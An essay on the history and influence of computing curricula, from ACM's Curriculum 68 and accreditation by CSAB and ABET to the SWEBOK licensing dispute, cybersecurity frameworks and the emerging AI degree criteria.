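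Ruskey, in *Teaching the Art of Computer Programming (TAOCP)*, describes Knuth's volumes as often bought and frequently cited but "almost never used for teaching". He had taken a course that did use them in 1973, at the University of California, San Diego. One of Knuth's former students taught data structures and assembly language together from the first volume, and the class programmed linked lists for MIX, a computer Knuth had invented for the book. Ruskey thought such courses no longer existed. He later taught two courses from drafts of the fourth volume, but 21 of the 24 places went to graduate students. He thought the books were too difficult for most teachers and students, and that a course based on the first volume would have to replace three standard ones. His account is one enthusiast's impression rather than a survey, and the book may have been more common in classrooms in the early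 1970s.

The ACM's 1974 curriculum meeting is a more serious difficulty for Ensmenger's argument. Knuth had published three volumes by then, yet Engel's summary of the discussion left algorithms out. If Knuth had already established the field as the science of algorithms, the people planning its degrees would surely have mentioned algorithms. The argument is more convincing for research than for undergraduate teaching. Ruskey notes that undergraduates study many topics from the first and third volumes, but they probably learn them from shorter books that match their courses.

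### Publishers without a course to aim at

The 1991 curriculum is a useful test of the market explanation because it replaced courses with knowledge units. A contributor to the 2001 report told Dziallas and Fincher that the 1991 curriculum "gave no guidance to publishers" because nobody could write a book for a particular course in it. A participant in the 1991 effort remembered textbook authors asking for a series of courses, and thought the request made perfect sense from their point of view.

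The 2001 group had brought detailed courses back, so its members had some motive to stress this fault. But the experience with the 1991 committee's "breadth-first" introductions supports their criticism. Although some committee members helped write a series of textbooks for this approach, a shortage of books held it back.

Publishers can fit a textbook to a curriculum that doesn't name courses if one of its areas is about the size of a course. The 2013 report was also organized by topic, and its core had 41 hours of discrete structures, about one course. The publisher of Gersting's *Mathematical Structures for Computer Science* (2015) advertised the seventh edition as the first discrete mathematics textbook revised to meet the proposed standards. Gersting worked from a draft of the report and added, among other things, a section on probability. A publisher would have found it much harder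 to use units that each department might spread across several courses.

### Artificial intelligence

The ACM's 1968 reading list for artificial intelligence had 66 entries, 13 of them articles from a single collection, *Computers and Thought*. Teachers had to put together a course from these and dozens of other papers and books. By 2013, according to a participant in that year's curriculum, a huge number of institutions, especially in North America, were using the same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

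Dziallas and Fincher treat this as a case in which a textbook inspired part of the curriculum. The participant was contrasting artificial intelligence with another area, whose group had no standard textbooks to "reverse engineer" and had to start more or less from scratch. Russell and Norvig's book had already led many teachers to teach similar courses, so the artificial intelligence group could describe an existing consensus, though the remark does not prove that the group copied the book's table of contents.

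A curriculum is most likely to shape textbooks when teachers need a course and have no adequate book for it, as with discrete structures in 1968. Even then, the course has to fit into one book, and the book's author will change it. Once many departments have adopted the same book, a committee that wants a different course has to persuade them to give up the book too, so it is easier for the committee to base its curriculum on the book.

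## Did universities follow the curricula?

In 1971, Gerald Engel surveyed 26 institutions that awarded doctorates in computer or information science to find out how much of Curriculum 68 they taught. According to Hemmendinger's summary, between 22 and 25 of them offered each of the eight compulsory courses or something similar. Engel included courses in other departments, so a university counted as offering discrete structures if its mathematicians taught it.

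Only 14 of the 26 had an undergraduate programme in the subject, and these were much further from the plan:

| Course | Undergraduate programmes offering it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Introduction to Computing | 14 |
| Computers and Programming | 12 |
| Programming Languages | 10 |
| Each of the other five compulsory courses | 7 to 9 |
| Each of three optional intermediate courses | 4 |
| Each of the remaining courses | 1 or 2 |

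At most seven of the 14 could have offered the whole core, although the ACM had designed it for a bachelor's degree. Hemmendinger suggests that departments did not yet consider much of the material suitable for undergraduates. He still thinks programmes as a whole matched the curriculum surprisingly well.

Engel's sample made a good match more likely, because universities with doctoral programmes had more specialists than most and several of them had supplied members of the ACM's committee. The figures do not cover small colleges. A "similar" course could also have left out half of the ACM's outline, since several outlines contained more than a semester's work. Even these universities seldom offered some of the advanced courses, including simulation, graphics and large-scale information processing.

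### What department heads reported

The next survey with published details came almost thirty years later. To prepare the 2001 curriculum, the CC2001 Task Force mailed a short questionnaire to the head of every computer science department in the United States and Canada, and also put it on the web. The task force asked whether and how people had used the 1991 curriculum, and which features had helped. It received about 30 replies by post and 124 through the web. More than 98% of respondents wanted a new report.

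The task force's draft does not report how many had used the old one. Hemmendinger describes a survey of about 150 departments, but anyone could answer on the web, so fewer departments may have taken part. People who cared about model curricula were also more likely to reply, which may help to explain the 98%. The most telling result, which Hemmendinger reports without a figure, is that many departments were still using the courses of Curriculum 78, apparently preferring a twenty-year-old plan to its replacement.

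Before the 2013 revision, the committee asked department heads how they had used the reports of 2001 and 2008. One of its members described the survey to Dziallas and Fincher. There were five possible answers:

- They had not used the report at all.
- They had looked at it without paying much attention.
- They had read it for guidance and to understand trends.
- They had implemented significant portions of it.
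- They had implemented all of it.

The answers formed a bell curve, with "for guidance" the most common. The member gave no numbers. A department head who had read a report "for guidance" might have changed three courses or none. Dziallas and Fincher add that one of the most common uses people report is reassurance, where a department compares the report with what it already teaches and decides that the two are close enough. That department would count as following the curriculum even though it had changed nothing in response. Some committee members pointed instead to the number of downloads, or of textbooks that cited a report, but a download does not show that anyone changed a degree.

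### The mathematics requirements

Published degree requirements are stronger evidence than department heads' impressions. *An Analysis of the Math Requirements of 199 CS BS/BA Degrees* (2024) examined computer science degrees at 158 American universities. The sample was drawn from institutions that awarded at least 150 computing degrees in 2021, excluding interdisciplinary degrees and a few other cases. The paper estimates that the sample covers about 60% of that year's computer science graduates, but it leaves out small colleges.

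The table sets their results beside the compulsory minimum in CS2023.

| Mathematics course | Degrees requiring it, out of 199 | Compulsory hours in CS2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete mathematics | 198 | 29 |
| Calculus 1 | 191 | None |
| Calculus 2 | 152 | None |
| Probability or statistics | 140 | 21 |
| Linear algebra | 116 | 5 |
| Calculus 3 | 43 | None |

Only one degree, in application development, did not include discrete mathematics. Computer science departments have therefore adopted the course that Curriculum 68 introduced, and they mostly still teach it themselves. They teach it in 130 of the degrees and mathematics departments teach it in 51, while students on another 17 can take it in either department.

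But departments agree almost as strongly on calculus, which the ACM's minimum no longer includes. CS2023 was too new to have affected many of these degrees, so the gap does not mean that departments had rejected it. The researchers suggest that calculus requirements, especially early ones, may survive from when computer science departments grew out of mathematics and engineering. They also doubt that most computing courses need calculus. In 75 of the degrees, neither discrete mathematics nor any core computing course directly requires calculus 1.

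Departments agree much less about the order of courses. Curriculum 68 put discrete structures before data structures, programming languages and computer organization. Of the 199 degrees, 73 require students to take discrete mathematics before or alongside data structures, 22 before or alongside programming languages and 18 before or alongside computer organization. These counts include only direct requirements, so they miss prerequisites that run through a third course. Even so, most departments have kept the discrete mathematics course but not the committee's sequence.

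Some departments have calculus requirements that the ACM's curricula have never recommended. In 37 degrees, students must take calculus 1 before or alongside their first programming course, and 64 degrees require it before discrete mathematics. Since only about a fifth of American high school students take calculus, these requirements can keep beginners from trying computer science.

### The ethics requirements

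Social and ethical issues have been in the required part of the curriculum since 1991. *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 250 bachelor's degrees in 33 countries to see how many departments required a course on these issues. The sample included 148 universities from the top 200 in a world ranking for computer science, plus 102 American research universities. It excluded universities that did not publish their requirements in English, so Asia, Africa and South America are underrepresented.

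Weichert and colleagues counted a course only if it was mainly about the ethical, legal, political or social implications of computing. A general ethics course did not count, and neither did a security course with some discussion of ethics. They put each degree in one of four categories:

| Ethics course | US public (106) | US private (39) | Outside the US (105) | All (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
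| Required | 45% | 26% | 24% | 33% |
| One way to meet a specific requirement | 6% | 15% | 2% | 6% |
| Elective only | 14% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| Not offered | 35% | 36% | 62% | 46% |

Among the 43 American universities in the ranking, the higher-ranked ones were less likely to offer an ethics course. Fourteen of the 26 in the top 100 had none, compared with five of the 17 ranked lower. Outside the United States, many degrees last three years instead of four and leave little room for electives. Weichert and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between American universities and those elsewhere, but they argue that a department that chooses nearly all of its students' courses has more responsibility to include ethics.

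CS2023 recommends a mixture of separate ethics courses, ethics teaching within technical courses, and final projects, so a department without an ethics course may still be following the ACM. The 33% figure therefore understates how many students learn some ethics. For *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (2026), Barkhuff and Zegura also looked for ethics teaching within other courses. They took a random sample of 100 four-year programmes at public and non-profit universities in the United States, including the small colleges that most studies leave out, and found that 55% required ethics in some form. The true share could be higher, because published descriptions may omit brief discussions inside technical courses. Still, nearly half of these programmes had no visible requirement more than thirty years after the ACM first made the topic compulsory.

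Lack of time seems to limit the teaching of computer ethics more than open opposition does. Weichert and colleagues cite a survey of 61 European universities, 36% of which taught no computer ethics. Of those, 73% blamed a lack of time, 73% blamed a lack of available staff, and half said their staff lacked the expertise. Another survey they cite drew nearly 140 responses, mainly from teachers at American universities. Most supported teaching ethics, but 40% agreed that it took students' attention away from core computing courses. The invitation had mentioned ethics, so teachers uninterested in it were probably less likely to answer.

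The ACM has supported teaching both discrete mathematics and ethics for decades. Departments treat the two subjects differently, probably in large part because other courses depend on discrete mathematics. In 117 of the 199 degrees in the mathematics study, students have to take it before or alongside algorithms. A department that dropped it would have to rewrite its algorithms course, and the teacher of that course would object. If the same department dropped ethics, it could leave its other courses unchanged. The ACM also makes a required topic easier to skip when it lets departments spread the topic across several courses, because no single teacher has to cover it and outsiders have trouble telling whether anyone does.

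### Accreditation as enforcement

An accrediting body has more power over departments than the ACM, because it can refuse or withdraw a public mark of quality.

The computer scientist Stuart Zweben sat on the ACM's governing council during the enrolment boom of the 1980s. According to a profile of him by ABET, which now accredits American engineering and computing degrees, the council worried that parents and students could not tell a reasonable computer science programme from one that merely used the name. When it voted on whether to create an accrediting board, only three of its 25 members, including Zweben, were against. He supported accreditation but saw little interest from industry, and he wanted employers to back the plan before it went ahead. He later became the board's president.

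Engel, who was closely involved, gave another reason for the board in *An Interview with Gerald L. Engel* (Russell, 2013). The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had each published a curriculum in the late 1970s, and people who compared the two found them remarkably alike. One accrediting body could therefore cover both liberal arts and engineering programmes, although its founders had to persuade each side to accept it.

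The two societies set up the Computing Sciences Accreditation Board (CSAB) in 1984, according to the board's account of its first years, *Computer Science Program Accreditation*. *Changes in Computer Science Accreditation* gives the year as 1982. The board's commission accredited its first programmes in June 1986. The total had reached 171 by about 2002, with slightly more than half in colleges of arts and science and about a third in engineering. ABET and CSAB agreed in 1998 to combine their work, and in July 2001 a new ABET commission took over accrediting computing degrees. CSAB is still the lead society for the computer science criteria.

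The rules became less prescriptive over the same period. Hemmendinger says that CSAB's early rules required about a year and a half of computer science and a year of science and mathematics, and also covered laboratories and the number of teachers. Evaluators decided which requirements were essential using checklists that the board did not publish, so universities had difficulty interpreting the rules. Criteria that came into general use in 2000–01 separated minimum standards from advice and moved many of the numerical requirements into the advice. A department could also satisfy the purpose of a rule in another way. In return, it had to set objectives for its graduates and check whether it was meeting them.

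A computer science degree now has to meet the following requirements, set out in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026*:

- **Computing:** at least 40 semester credit hours. Students need "substantial coverage" of algorithms, theory, programming languages and software development, and "exposure" to five other topics, including operating systems, networking and computer architecture.
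- **Mathematics:** at least 15 hours, including discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, at a level at least as rigorous as introductory calculus.
- **Other study:** some science outside computing, and a major project.
- **All computing degrees:** security and privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals, organizations and society.
- **Staff:** enough competent teachers to cover the curriculum, some of them full-time with doctorates in computer science.

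Students in ABET-accredited programs now take more computing than the 30 hours Curriculum 68 asked for, and may take less mathematics than its 18 hours. ABET specifies topics and leaves the courses to departments. It deals with ethics mainly by requiring that graduates be able to recognize their professional responsibilities and make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles. A department can meet this requirement without an ethics course, and Weichert and colleagues suggest that ABET should consider adding ethics to its required content.

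### How far accreditation reaches

Accredited programmes appear to take ethics more seriously. Quinn (2006) surveyed American departments with accredited programmes and found that all of them addressed the accreditor's ethics rule in some way. 55% required students to take the department's own ethics course, 15% used a course from elsewhere in the university, usually philosophy, and 30% covered the subject in other computing courses, such as software engineering or the senior project. Weichert and colleagues object that Quinn's fifty universities were mostly smaller public ones and cannot represent the whole country. This is a fair objection, but the survey is still informative about accredited programmes. Barkhuff and Zegura also found that accreditation was a major driver of ethics requirements.

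Neither result proves that accreditation caused departments to teach ethics, because those that already taught it could apply for accreditation more easily. The mathematics figures have the same problem. Accredited degrees in the sample of 199 require an average of 5.1 mathematics courses and the others 4.2, but many engineering colleges might have required more mathematics anyway.

A change in ABET's accreditation rules gives better evidence. Starting with its 2019 criteria, ABET no longer expected calculus specifically and asked only for mathematics of equivalent rigour, hoping that departments would choose what best suited their degrees. None of the 83 accredited programmes in the sample dropped calculus 1 in response, and only a handful dropped calculus 2. ABET's rule was evidently not the main reason these degrees included calculus. Adding a requirement might have more effect than removing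 one, since a department that ignored it would risk losing its accreditation.

The 83 accredited programmes make up 42% of the sample, so most large computer science degrees in the United States are not accredited. According to Engel, staff at places like Stanford asked why they should bother. Carnegie Mellon still had no computing accreditation in 2013, when he was interviewed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had applied at once. He thought it felt it should support the system even though it considered itself better than everyone else. He thought the staff of leading departments cared mainly about research, and pointed out that accreditation brings a university no money.

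Engineering departments have less choice about accreditation than computer science departments. Many American states require engineers to hold an accredited degree before they can practise, so a university that lets its accreditation lapse harms its own graduates. Computer scientists have generally not needed a licence. Accreditation is more useful to little-known computer science departments, because well-known ones can attract students and employers by reputation. It can also help teachers in a weak position. Engel remembered complaints, especially from smaller colleges, about administrators who would assign a sociology professor to the beginning computing course because he had once written a program. In *Accreditation and the Boundaries of Computer Science, 1984-1999*, Russell describes how CSAB had to persuade universities that accreditation was worth having, and how some resisted or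 ignored it.

A university can also keep an accredited degree and offer another that does not follow the accreditor's rules. In 2015 Florida International University wanted a degree with less mathematics and science, because many students were failing to finish or choosing other subjects. It was unwilling to give up accreditation, so it kept its accredited Bachelor of Science and created a Bachelor of Arts in computer science without calculus or physics. The new degree still required discrete structures and statistics. It now has more than 60% of the university's computer science students, although the accredited degree has grown as well. Because accreditation applies to individual programmes, the accreditor's rules do not cover most of these students.

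ABET also depends on the consent of the departments it regulates. In February 2025, after reviewing public comments, the board of CSAB dropped a proposal to require substantial coverage of artificial intelligence and software engineering in every accredited computer science degree. CSAB (2026) announced that in July 2026 the commission had approved a different proposal for public comment. The proposal would add the responsible use of artificial intelligence to the required topics for all computing degrees, and a final decision is due in autumn 2027. Degrees in artificial intelligence are to have separate criteria.

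### Did the curricula create agreement or record it?

If many departments teach what a curriculum recommends, they may have changed their courses to fit it, or the committee may have written down what they were already teaching.

The evidence that Curriculum 68 influenced teaching is strongest for discrete structures. No textbook covered the whole course in 1968, so few universities could have been teaching it in that form. Three years later, at least 22 of Engel's 26 institutions offered the course or something similar. More direct evidence comes from Korfhage and the mathematicians at Simon Fraser, who worked openly from the ACM's course descriptions.

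Introduction to Computing drew on Perlis's existing course at Carnegie. It was the only course that all 14 of Engel's undergraduate programmes offered, but every department needs a first course, and most would have had one without the ACM.

Most of the committee's members and consultants already worked at universities that taught computing, including early centres such as Purdue and Stanford, which supports the idea that the committee recorded existing practice. Engel found three years later that leading universities taught most of the compulsory courses, but some of these may have been courses the committee had drawn on. The members and consultants also trained new teachers and hired one another, so departments could have grown more alike even if the ACM had published nothing.

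Opinions differ most about Curriculum 78. A contributor to the 2001 report told Dziallas and Fincher that it had more impact than any other and "really redefined the field". This contributor thought the 1968 report had less effect because so few places taught computer science when it came out. A contributor to the 1991 report complained instead that Curriculum 78 only copied large universities. Hemmendinger calls it as much a reflection of how courses had developed as an influence on them. The two contributors could both be right, about different departments. A plan that described Purdue's teaching could still have changed a college that was hiring its second computer scientist. The lasting use of "CS1" shows that the report spread a common vocabulary, but a department can rename its first programming course without changing what it teaches.

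Hemmendinger sees the 1968 and 1991 reports as attempts to define an approach to the subject, and those of 1978 and 2001 as reactions to them. In 1968 a new department often had no existing courses to replace. By 1991 most departments had established courses, with staff and textbooks to match, and few adopted the broad introductions that the committee wanted. Curriculum 68 therefore probably did more to create agreement than any of its successors, although it drew heavily on what a few universities already did.

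The surveys cannot show whether the committee caused the agreement or only recorded a trend, because none of them followed the same departments from before a report to after it. A historian could test this better by using old university catalogues to trace course requirements from about 1964 to 1976 in two groups of universities, those that supplied the committee's members and consultants and those that did not. If the committee only recorded a trend, the unconnected universities should have been adding the recommended courses just as fast before March 1968 as afterwards. If it caused the agreement, they should have started adding courses faster after that date, mainly those the ACM recommended.

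Disagreements between committees would make the test stronger. For example, the ACM required a course in numerical methods in 1968, but the engineers of the COSINE Committee did not. If computer science departments then began to require the subject and engineering departments did not, a general enthusiasm for computing would not explain the difference. Discrete structures could be a second test, because the ACM moved the course out of the computing core in 1979 and put it back in 2001. If departments were following the ACM, many would have moved the course to the mathematics department and made it optional for most computing courses after 1979, then reversed both changes after 2001.

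## What happened when other computing fields tried to fix a core?

Software engineering, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence each now have lists of what their students or practitioners should know. By the time people wrote these lists, most universities already had computing departments, so nobody needed a list to justify hiring a first professor. But several organizations thought they were entitled to write one, and they wanted it for different purposes. In software engineering, this led the ACM to abandon a project it had helped start.

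### Software engineering

Software engineering is the study of how to build and maintain large programs reliably and at a reasonable cost. Thompson's *Education and Software Engineering* traces the subject to a NATO conference in 1968, the year of Curriculum 68. American universities did not begin to offer master's degrees in it until the late 1970s, and Imperial College London started one of the first two British undergraduate programmes in 1985.

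From 1993 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society worked together to make software engineering a recognized profession, and in 1998 they set up a permanent committee to coordinate the work. Its projects included a code of ethics, recommendations for degrees, and the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK), an organized list of the topics considered part of the field. An early draft divided software engineering into ten areas and named seven related disciplines whose content it left to others, much as the 1968 committee had done with its "related areas".

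According to IEEE's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, the project's industrial advisers wanted it to contain what a graduate with four years of work experience would study for a licensing exam. To turn this body of knowledge into a curriculum, a university still has to decide how much of it a student can learn without that experience, and what to teach from other subjects. The advisers' definition also connected SWEBOK with licensing, which had played no part in the ACM's curricula.

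That connection began to matter in June 1998, when the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a branch of engineering. Someone with a Texas licence could use the title of engineer, sell engineering services to the public and work on public projects. The board asked the two societies to help it decide what its licensing exam should test.

### Why the ACM withdrew

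The ACM appointed an advisory panel, which asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers. The board replied, "To assure the public safety." The panel agreed that nobody knew how to set an exam that would do that. A professional who signs off the design of a building can rely on building codes, but programmers had nothing similar. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that they did not have a rich enough vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound. The Texas scheme also applied only to consultants, not to engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems.

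The panel was divided. Some members thought states would license software engineers regardless, so the ACM might as well help. Some also hoped licensing would make the field mature faster. The majority feared that the ACM's help would mislead people into believing that the profession knew how to guarantee safe software. In May 1999 the ACM's council sided with the majority and declared licensing premature.

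The council still supported a body of knowledge. It set up one task force to assess the SWEBOK project and another to study safety-critical software. *So-Called Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* (Ray, 2003) reproduces some of the findings, which were as critical of SWEBOK as of licensing. SWEBOK deliberately left out specialized knowledge, such as techniques for writing software that must respond within a fixed time. Engineers need that knowledge to build most safety-critical systems. The exam meant to protect the public in Texas would therefore have been based on a list that omitted much of the knowledge needed to make dangerous systems safe.

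In June 2000 the council withdrew from the joint committee. The ACM later explained in Communications of the ACM that the committee's work had become too closely associated with licensing. In the United States, a software engineer could be licensed only as a Professional Engineer, and candidates had to answer questions on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The ACM also thought that the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce dependable software, but that knowledge and practice were "too immature to give such assurances".

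Notkin (2000) wrote in *SIGSOFT Annual Report* that the leaders and members of the ACM's software engineering group were divided, and the group took no public position. Notkin chaired the task force on SWEBOK. Thompson, who chaired an international working group on professional education, blamed the withdrawal on an influential group within the ACM. He thought it was extremely bad luck that SWEBOK got caught up in the dispute over licensing. But Thompson's account underestimates the disagreement, because the ACM's reviewers had also objected to the document's content.

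### The dispute over SWEBOK's content

The IEEE Computer Society carried on without the ACM. When it invited comments on a new version, Kaner (2003), in *Software Engineering’s “Body of Knowledge”*, urged people to write in and oppose the whole project. Kaner was a software engineering professor and lawyer who had served on the ACM's panel on licensing and safety-critical software. He pointed out that only about 340 people had voted on the previous draft. Just over 300 had approved it, but he thought some of them had a financial interest in the result, such as trainers who could sell courses for the exam.

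Kaner's legal objection was that courts would treat a list behind a licensing exam as the profession's official standard. Engineers could defend themselves against a malpractice claim by showing that they had followed the list. Using a better method that conflicted with it would be legally risky, so the list could discourage people from improving on it.

He also thought the list was out of date. *SWEBOK Problems, Part 2* complained that the draft was based on the tables of contents of the main textbooks and was meant to exclude innovative practices. For example, the draft stated that programmers test individual units of a program once the coding is quite mature. In test-driven development, which was then new to many programmers, a programmer first writes a small test, checks that the program fails it, and then writes just enough code to pass. Kaner considered this the most important advance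 in testing in thirty years, but the draft left it out.

Grady Booch, a prominent software designer who had reviewed an earlier draft, called it "misguided, naive, incoherent". The project's advisory board had already answered the ACM's criticism in April 2001 by unanimously passing a motion that "due process was followed" and that the guide was ready for two years of trials. Kaner replied that following a process does not create a consensus if important people still disagree at the end.

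Kaner strongly opposed document-heavy methods, and some of his comments on the testing chapter are matters of taste. But the IEEE Computer Society has since conceded part of his case. The current edition, version 4.0, has eighteen areas. Its editors worked agile development, the family of flexible methods that includes test-driven development, into several of them and added areas on software architecture, operations and security. The mathematics has needed far less revision than the advice on how to run a project. The mathematics chapter includes all four parts of the ACM's 1968 course in discrete structures: sets, algebraic structures, logic and graphs.

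SWEBOK also gained some official standing. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it as a technical report, and the IEEE Computer Society published a full edition in 2004. The society still lists support for licensing among its purposes.

### Degrees without licences

The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society did agree on guidelines for undergraduate degrees in software engineering, which they published in August 2004 with their own list of required knowledge. *SE2004*, an article summarizing the guidelines, describes their sample courses and several patterns for arranging them. The two societies revised the guidelines in *Software Engineering 2014* (2015).

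The 2004 guidelines went through more open consultation than Curriculum 68 had, with workshops at major conferences and every comment posted online with a response. The reviewers included people from both sides of the earlier dispute, such as Notkin and Dennis Frailey, who had argued for licensing in *Communications of the ACM*. It probably helped that the document could not stop anyone from working. People who disagreed about whether the state should license engineers could still agree on what a student should learn about testing.

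Thompson called the guidelines a major success that gave software engineering international academic credibility. His evidence was the quality of the consultation, which the ACM's education board praised as a model for future curricula. He did not report how many universities used them. He was more cautious about professional practice, where people could not agree on how to decide which methods were best.

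An American licensing exam in software engineering finally began in 2013. The IEEE Computer Society and the Texas board helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) counted only 81 candidates in the first five sittings and 19 registrations for April 2018, and decided to drop the exam after April 2019.

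The ACM had worried that licensing would harm the field, but most software engineers had no use for a licence because they could find work without one. Software engineering is now well established in universities, with its own degree guidelines and accreditation, though most practitioners have never had to prove that they know its core.

### Cybersecurity

The US government was involved in cybersecurity education well before the professional societies published a model degree. In 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, designated its first seven university centres of academic excellence. Universities applied by showing that their courses covered the government's training standards. The agency later replaced these standards with knowledge units, which the ACM had used in 1991. A designated university could advertise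 the government's approval, and its students could apply for Defense Department scholarships that required them to work for the government after graduation.

The societies' own model curriculum, *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017*, came out at the end of that year. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote it with two groups that specialized in information systems security and security education. It divides the subject into eight areas by what people are trying to protect: data, software, component, connection, system, human, organizational and societal security. A student learning to protect hospital records would study encryption under data security, fraudulent emails to staff under human security, and privacy law under societal security. Some ideas recur in every area, such as risk and "adversarial thinking", which means working out what an attacker would do.

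Britain paid for its own list, the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK). A team led by the University of Bristol published the first full version in 2019, with nineteen areas, and added two more in 2021. Specialists wrote a long chapter on each area, so teachers can use CyBOK as a reference book as well as a list. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on the subject, uses CyBOK when certifying university degrees.

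ABET also has criteria for cybersecurity degrees, and CSAB is responsible for them.

These frameworks coexist because they serve different purposes. The NSA wants to know which universities can train people for government work, and ABET needs minimum requirements that it can check. The professional societies were writing a model for departments in many countries, and the British team wanted to describe the knowledge itself. None of these groups loses much if the other frameworks continue. A department can often satisfy more than one framework with the same courses by drawing up a table that shows where it teaches each topic. This takes staff time but is much easier than teaching two different degrees.

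The best evidence of convergence is that ABET's criteria require fundamental topics from the same eight areas as the 2017 curriculum. CyBOK divides the material differently, but it also covers cryptography, networks, software, human behaviour and law. But the agreement is mainly about topics. Two departments could cover all eight areas and still train quite different people if one spent most of its time on programming and the other on managing risk in organizations.

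### Artificial intelligence in the computer science core

Curriculum 68 had a single optional course in artificial intelligence. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) reports that CS2023 gives the subject 12 of the 270 compulsory hours, or 4.4%, and that the 2013 curriculum gave it no core hours. The 2013 figure is true only of Tier 1, which every degree had to cover in full. That curriculum also put ten hours of artificial intelligence in Tier 2, so the increase was smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

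CS2023 divides artificial intelligence into twelve knowledge units. Five have compulsory hours:

- fundamental issues
- search
- basic ways of representing knowledge and reasoning with it
- machine learning
- applications and societal impact

The other seven include robotics, computer vision and natural language processing, the field that produced large language models. A student can complete the core without studying any of these in depth. In a news release, the ACM called it "both essential and welcome" that an AI society had joined the authors. It also noted that the authors had included society, ethics and the profession in most of the other knowledge areas. But none of the twelve AI unit titles mentions safety, and only one refers to effects on people, which it combines with applications.

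Xia, Li and Cheng found that existing AI courses matched CS2023 well. Muzny and colleagues do not give this finding much weight, because the comparison relied on counting words and grouping courses with similar names. They also could not find documentation of any university that had applied CS2023 to its whole curriculum.

### The new AI degrees

Universities have started degrees in artificial intelligence before the field has agreed on a core. A Stanford University report found that 19 American universities offered a bachelor's degree in the subject in 2023, with 104 graduates. Muzny and colleagues counted 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April, when they also counted 89 minors, which are smaller programmes that students take alongside a major. They used software to search the websites of 569 institutions, which produced 86% of American computer science graduates in 2023,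 and people checked every programme it found. The survey covered only programmes in computing departments, so the national total is probably higher.

Competition was one reason for the growth. The Argonaut's *Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence at UI approved by Faculty Senate* (2026) describes how the University of Idaho came to add its degree. Boise State University had started one in autumn 2025, and Idaho State University was about to. "If we want to be competitive, I think we need degrees in this area," Terence Soule, a former head of the computer science department, told the senate. The current head, Steve Wang, said enrolment in general computer science was falling across the country, while specialized programmes such as the university's cybersecurity degree were still growing. He thought more than 30 institutions already had AI degrees, about half the number Muzny and colleagues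 had found a few weeks earlier.

The contents of these degrees vary a great deal. Of the 73 majors, 66 had complete requirements online. The compulsory AI courses ranged from 3 credits to 42, after the researchers had scaled every degree to 120 credits. Agreement also falls quickly as more courses are added to the list:

| Courses that the degree requires | Share of 66 AI majors |
|---|---|
| General AI | 92% |
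| Machine learning | 77% |
| General AI and machine learning | 70% |
| General AI, machine learning and AI ethics | 32% |
| General AI, machine learning, AI ethics and a final AI project | 14% |
| General AI, machine learning, AI ethics, natural language processing and computer vision | 8% |

Each of these AI majors requires a general AI course, machine learning, or both, but no single course appears in all of them. They have no core like that of computer science, where nearly all large American degrees require discrete mathematics.

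AI ethics is a separate required course in 37.9% of the majors and 24.1% of the minors. About 40% of American computer science degrees required a course on computing ethics, going by Weichert and colleagues' figures. The two studies used different samples and definitions, but there is no sign that departments are more likely to require an ethics course when the degree is in AI. Some departments may teach ethics within their technical courses.

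The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, has also brought dozens of educators together to discuss AI education. The title of its 2025 report refers to increasing "capacity in AI education". Departments may therefore have to find more teachers while they decide what to teach.

### ABET's first criteria for AI degrees

ABET made CSAB responsible for degrees in artificial intelligence and machine learning in October 2024. A year later it released draft criteria for public comment, according to its *Proposed Changes* page. ABET's computing commission approved the criteria in July 2026 (CSAB, 2026), and the Computing Area Delegation was due to take the final vote on 6 November. If the delegation approved them, they would take effect in autumn 2027.

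CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* sets out the text. A degree with artificial intelligence, machine learning or a similar term in its title would need at least 42 semester hours of AI and computing, covering seven fundamental topics:

- the foundations of AI, such as reasoning, search and knowledge representation
- programming, data structures and algorithms
- data and knowledge engineering
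- machine learning, including deep learning
- the design and implementation of AI solutions
- the systems and procedures for running AI in practice
- "secure, ethical, and responsible AI"

Students would also study more advanced topics and at least one application area of AI. The average major in Muzny and colleagues' survey already requires about 37 credits of specified AI and computing courses, plus about ten of AI electives, so many departments could probably reach 42 hours without making their degrees larger.

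The mathematics requirement departs more sharply from computer science. The criteria require nine hours that include statistics, linear algebra, probability and optimization (finding the best values for a set of quantities). Machine learning depends on all four. The list omits discrete mathematics, which ABET requires for computer science degrees. An AI student might still learn some of it in an algorithms course, but the criteria would not require it separately.

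The topic "secure, ethical, and responsible AI" has no minimum number of hours, and the criteria do not define any of the three adjectives, so one department could offer a full course and another a few lectures. The AI criteria do not contain the word "safety", and they do not mention testing models for dangerous abilities, checking whether a system pursues the aims its developers intended, or ensuring people can correct it or shut it down. A department could teach these under the seventh topic but would not have to.

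CSAB has put out for comment a separate proposal for all accredited computing degrees. It would list "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" among the techniques, skills and tools that students need for computing practice. There, the phrase seems to refer mainly to how a programmer uses AI at work, rather than how someone should build or test an AI system.

### Why the results differed

Governments had the most influence when they offered something universities wanted. The NSA's centres gave departments a public mark of quality and their students access to scholarships, so departments had a reason to match their courses to the agency's list. Texas, by contrast, offered a licence that most software engineers did not need. Artificial intelligence degrees grew quickly without a similar scheme because universities were competing for students.

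That demand makes a core both more useful and harder to impose. In 1968 the ACM could influence departments before they had settled on a degree. ABET is writing its AI criteria after dozens of universities have hired staff and advertised courses. If it required five specific courses, such as those in the last row of the table, more than nine in ten of the majors would have to change. Seven broad topics are much easier for departments to accept but do less to make the degrees alike.

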